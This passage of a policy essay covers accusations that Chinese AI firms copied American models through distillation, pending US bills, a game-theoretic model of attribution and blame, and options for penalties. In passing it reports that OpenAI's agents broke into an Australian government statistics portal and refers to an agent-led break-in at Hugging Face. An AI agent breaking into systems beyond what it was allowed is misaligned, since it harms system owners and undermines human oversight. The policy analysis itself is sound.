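The US government has been quicker to accuse Chinese companies of copying than to punish them for it. Its science adviser accused Moonshot in July, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, and the September advisory named five more companies. According to Uren, the Commerce Department had planned in June to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

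This seems not to have changed by mid-November. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still calling for Entity List sanctions against the laboratories accused of copying, and for Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. That bill is one of several before Congress:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House bill 8283) | Act against foreign copying of American models |
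| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, September 2026 | Create a federal board to investigate hacks by AI agents |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, October 2026 | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents |
| AI Cyber Defense Act, October 2026 | Have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks |
| Bipartisan review board bill, November 2026 | Create a cyber and AI review board |

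None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. Any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce them again.

The AI Cyber Defense Act deals most directly with defences against copying. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. The standards would cover attacks by people and organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The director of NIST could also designate others as "entities of concern", so a standards agency would have to decide who is responsible for attacks.

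Senator Ed Markey's September bill concerns attacks by AI agents, such as the one on Hugging Face. AI companies currently control most investigations of such incidents and decide what to publish. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal that an Australian government agency used. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August. It also reports that, according to Australia's prime minister, the company first told the government on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox.

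Markey's board would have five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. It could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers and forensic experts. It would mainly review agent-led hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. It would also study near misses and weaknesses in the AI supply chain, so it might be able to review a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

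Markey's board would not assign fault or legal liability, so engineers may speak more openly to its investigators, who would only want to prevent the next accident. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would instead make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). If both bills passed, a company's staff might fear that whatever they told the board would help a prosecutor.

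Neither bill would provide an independent check on the accusations of model copying, although investigators with subpoena powers could be just as useful there. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that the November proposal also covers safeguards for federal AI agents and better coordination between CISA and technology providers.

### When a victim should tolerate an attack

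Even a victim who knows who attacked them may be better off saying nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains why with a game in which an attacker decides whether to attack and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker.

An attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it. It might not be vulnerable because nobody can prove its involvement, or because the victim has no suitable way to retaliate. A knowledgeable victim can tell whether the attacker is vulnerable, while other victims have to guess. The attacker knows whether it is vulnerable, but not whether the victim is knowledgeable.

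The victim's payoffs after an attack are:

| Victim | Blames a vulnerable attacker | Blames an invulnerable attacker | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to guess | Gains g | Loses C | Loses n |
| Knowledgeable | Gains g | Loses c | Loses N |

A victim that knows who attacked it loses at least as much by staying silent as one that doesn't know (N ≥ n), because people ask why it did nothing despite knowing. A victim that is guessing loses at least as much from a failed accusation as one that knows (C ≥ c), because it accused someone on little evidence. The damage from the attack doesn't affect the decision to accuse or stay silent, since the victim has already suffered it.

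A knowledgeable victim should always blame a vulnerable attacker, and should blame an invulnerable one only if N is greater than c. A victim who has to guess needs an estimate, v, of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. Blame is the better choice when

vg − (1 − v)C > −n

which means that v must be greater than

v* = (C − n) / (g + C)

The paper's conclusion prints a different threshold, but this one follows from the payoffs.

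Suppose a provider suspects a foreign company of copying its model. In millions of dollars, a successful accusation would bring it 6, a failed one would cost 10, and silence would cost 2. The threshold is (10 − 2) / (6 + 10), or 0.5. The first two rows show how the choice depends on the provider's estimate, and the third shows what happens if public anger raises the cost of silence to 7:

| Probability that blame would hurt | Cost of silence | Expected result of blame | Result of silence | Better choice |
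|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | −5.2 | −2 | Silence |
| 0.7 | 2 | +1.2 | −2 | Blame |
| 0.3 | 7 | −5.2 | −7 | Blame |

In the third row, the provider has no new evidence and still expects to lose by speaking, but it speaks because it would now lose more by staying silent. Edwards and colleagues see something similar in the US response to Russian hacking during the 2016 election. The government blamed Russia under growing public pressure, although President Obama doubted that public shaming would work.

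The probability in the table is the chance that blame would hurt the attacker, not the chance that the attacker is guilty. A provider could be 95% sure that a company copied its model and still expect an accusation to achieve nothing. The game has only one possible attacker, so it leaves out the harm of falsely accusing an innocent company. This is a serious omission for anyone using the game to decide whether to accuse someone.

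The attacker does a similar calculation. An attacker that blame can't hurt should always attack. Suppose instead that the copying company is vulnerable, and would gain 4 from the attack but lose 10 if the provider blamed it. If the provider won't accuse anyone on a guess, the company risks blame only if the provider is knowledgeable. The company attacks if the probability of that is 0.25, because it expects to gain 1.5 (4 − 0.25 × 10), but not if it is 0.5, because it then expects to lose 1.

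Edwards and colleagues conclude that victims rarely benefit from improving their own ability to attribute attacks, and that reducing the attacker's gain or increasing its loss is more effective. The company in the example is an important exception, because better attribution alone would deter it. Better attribution wouldn't deter a company that stood to gain 12, which is more than it could lose by being blamed.

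The campaign attributed to Alibaba apparently continued after Anthropic's accusation in June, even though the company looks vulnerable to blame because it has American investors and does business in the United States. In the game, a company behaves this way if it gains more from copying than it loses from blame, or if it doesn't expect the blame to have consequences. The gain may well be large. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that copiers can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5% to 10% of the spending. That is a politician's estimate, but even a much smaller saving could outweigh some bad publicity.

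### Choosing when to go public

An accusation can have several aims, which require different evidence. To warn other victims, an accuser has to publish technical details, such as addresses and prompts. To win the support of other governments, it needs convincing proof of who was responsible. To stop the attacker, it should have a penalty ready and say what the attacker must do to have it lifted.

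The Netherlands handled one such case in 2018 with unusual care. On 13 April, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The Dutch government expelled them but didn't announce the case until 4 October, and spent part of the time in between seeking support from other countries. On the day of the announcement, the United States indicted seven Russian officers, including the four, and within another day 17 other states and two international organisations had backed the Dutch.

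The Dutch could publish passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from the officers' barracks to a Moscow airport without exposing a secret source. A provider that accuses a company of copying can seldom do the same, because its best evidence often reveals how it detects copying. Before making the accusation public, it should also consider what it could still learn by continuing to watch the company, and whether someone else is likely to publish first.

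A private warning is sometimes a better first step than a public accusation. If a researcher has copied a model without permission, the provider can warn the researcher's employer, who can stop the copying quietly, and the provider can still go public if nothing changes. An official accusation may also prejudice a later criminal trial.

Public exposure seems to disrupt attackers more than it deters them. Researchers at Columbia University studied nine advanced hacking groups and found that they paused their operations after being exposed, but later resumed similar behaviour. The pause is useful to defenders who need time to repair their systems.

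### Whether defenders need a name

Just Security argues that governments need to know which organisations to penalise for copying machine learning systems. It describes providers' own defences as a form of triage, because a copier that loses its accounts can replace them within hours and suffers no other penalty. The copying will continue as long as the expected benefit is high and the penalty is close to zero, and only governments can impose a large enough penalty.

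Just Security proposes three stages of penalties. The Commerce Department would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. The president would then use emergency economic powers to stop American cloud companies from renting them computers for training, and to sanction the people and proxy services involved in the copying. If the companies still didn't stop, the government would block almost all business with them. Each stage would include conditions for lifting the penalties, such as a verifiable promise to close the false accounts. Just Security acknowledges that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

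Some older evidence suggests that exposure can change behaviour. Edwards and colleagues mention a documented fall in Chinese economic espionage against American companies in the mid-2010s and say fear of exposure might explain it, but they don't test that explanation.

Uren thinks that accusations and moderate restrictions will achieve little because copying is a by-product of the much larger trade in resold access. If DeepSeek stopped buying, other customers would keep the proxy services in business, and the services would still have conversations to sell. In June the US government briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Uren says this probably would have stopped Chinese copying, but only by keeping nearly everyone else from using the models too.

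A House committee's findings support Uren's description of the market. According to ASIS International, the committee examined two public collections of code for relaying requests to American models and found that people had copied and modified them about 11,000 times. On the shopping site Taobao, leading listings for access to Claude showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. But the committee reached the opposite conclusion to Uren's and recommended heavier civil and criminal penalties.

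Zhipu's case shows the limits of the Entity List. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic says the company was copying Claude on a large scale in June and July 2026. The listing wasn't a punishment for copying, so Zhipu may have had no reason to think that stopping would get it removed from the list. The list also works by restricting exports to a company, and false accounts let Zhipu use American models without importing anything. Just Security notes that listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to continue restricted work, and that others train models in foreign data centres.

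By late November 2026, the pressure seemed to be having an effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a new Commerce Department rule and a clampdown by American AI companies at the same time. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. That forecast is about chips, so it is little evidence of whether public accusations work. Because the restrictions on chips and on copying tightened together, nobody can yet separate their effects.

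The value of attribution also depends on who is defending. A bank with a stolen key gains most from revoking it quickly and finding out how it leaked, and the thief's name would rarely justify a long investigation. A provider that faces the same few organisations every month has more use for attribution, because it can look for their habits in new accounts, but it shouldn't leave a vulnerability unfixed while it investigates. A government that wants to penalise a company has to establish who was responsible. If it also penalises proxy services, as Just Security suggests, it will at least act against the market that Uren describes, though a service that operates under false names can reopen under another one.
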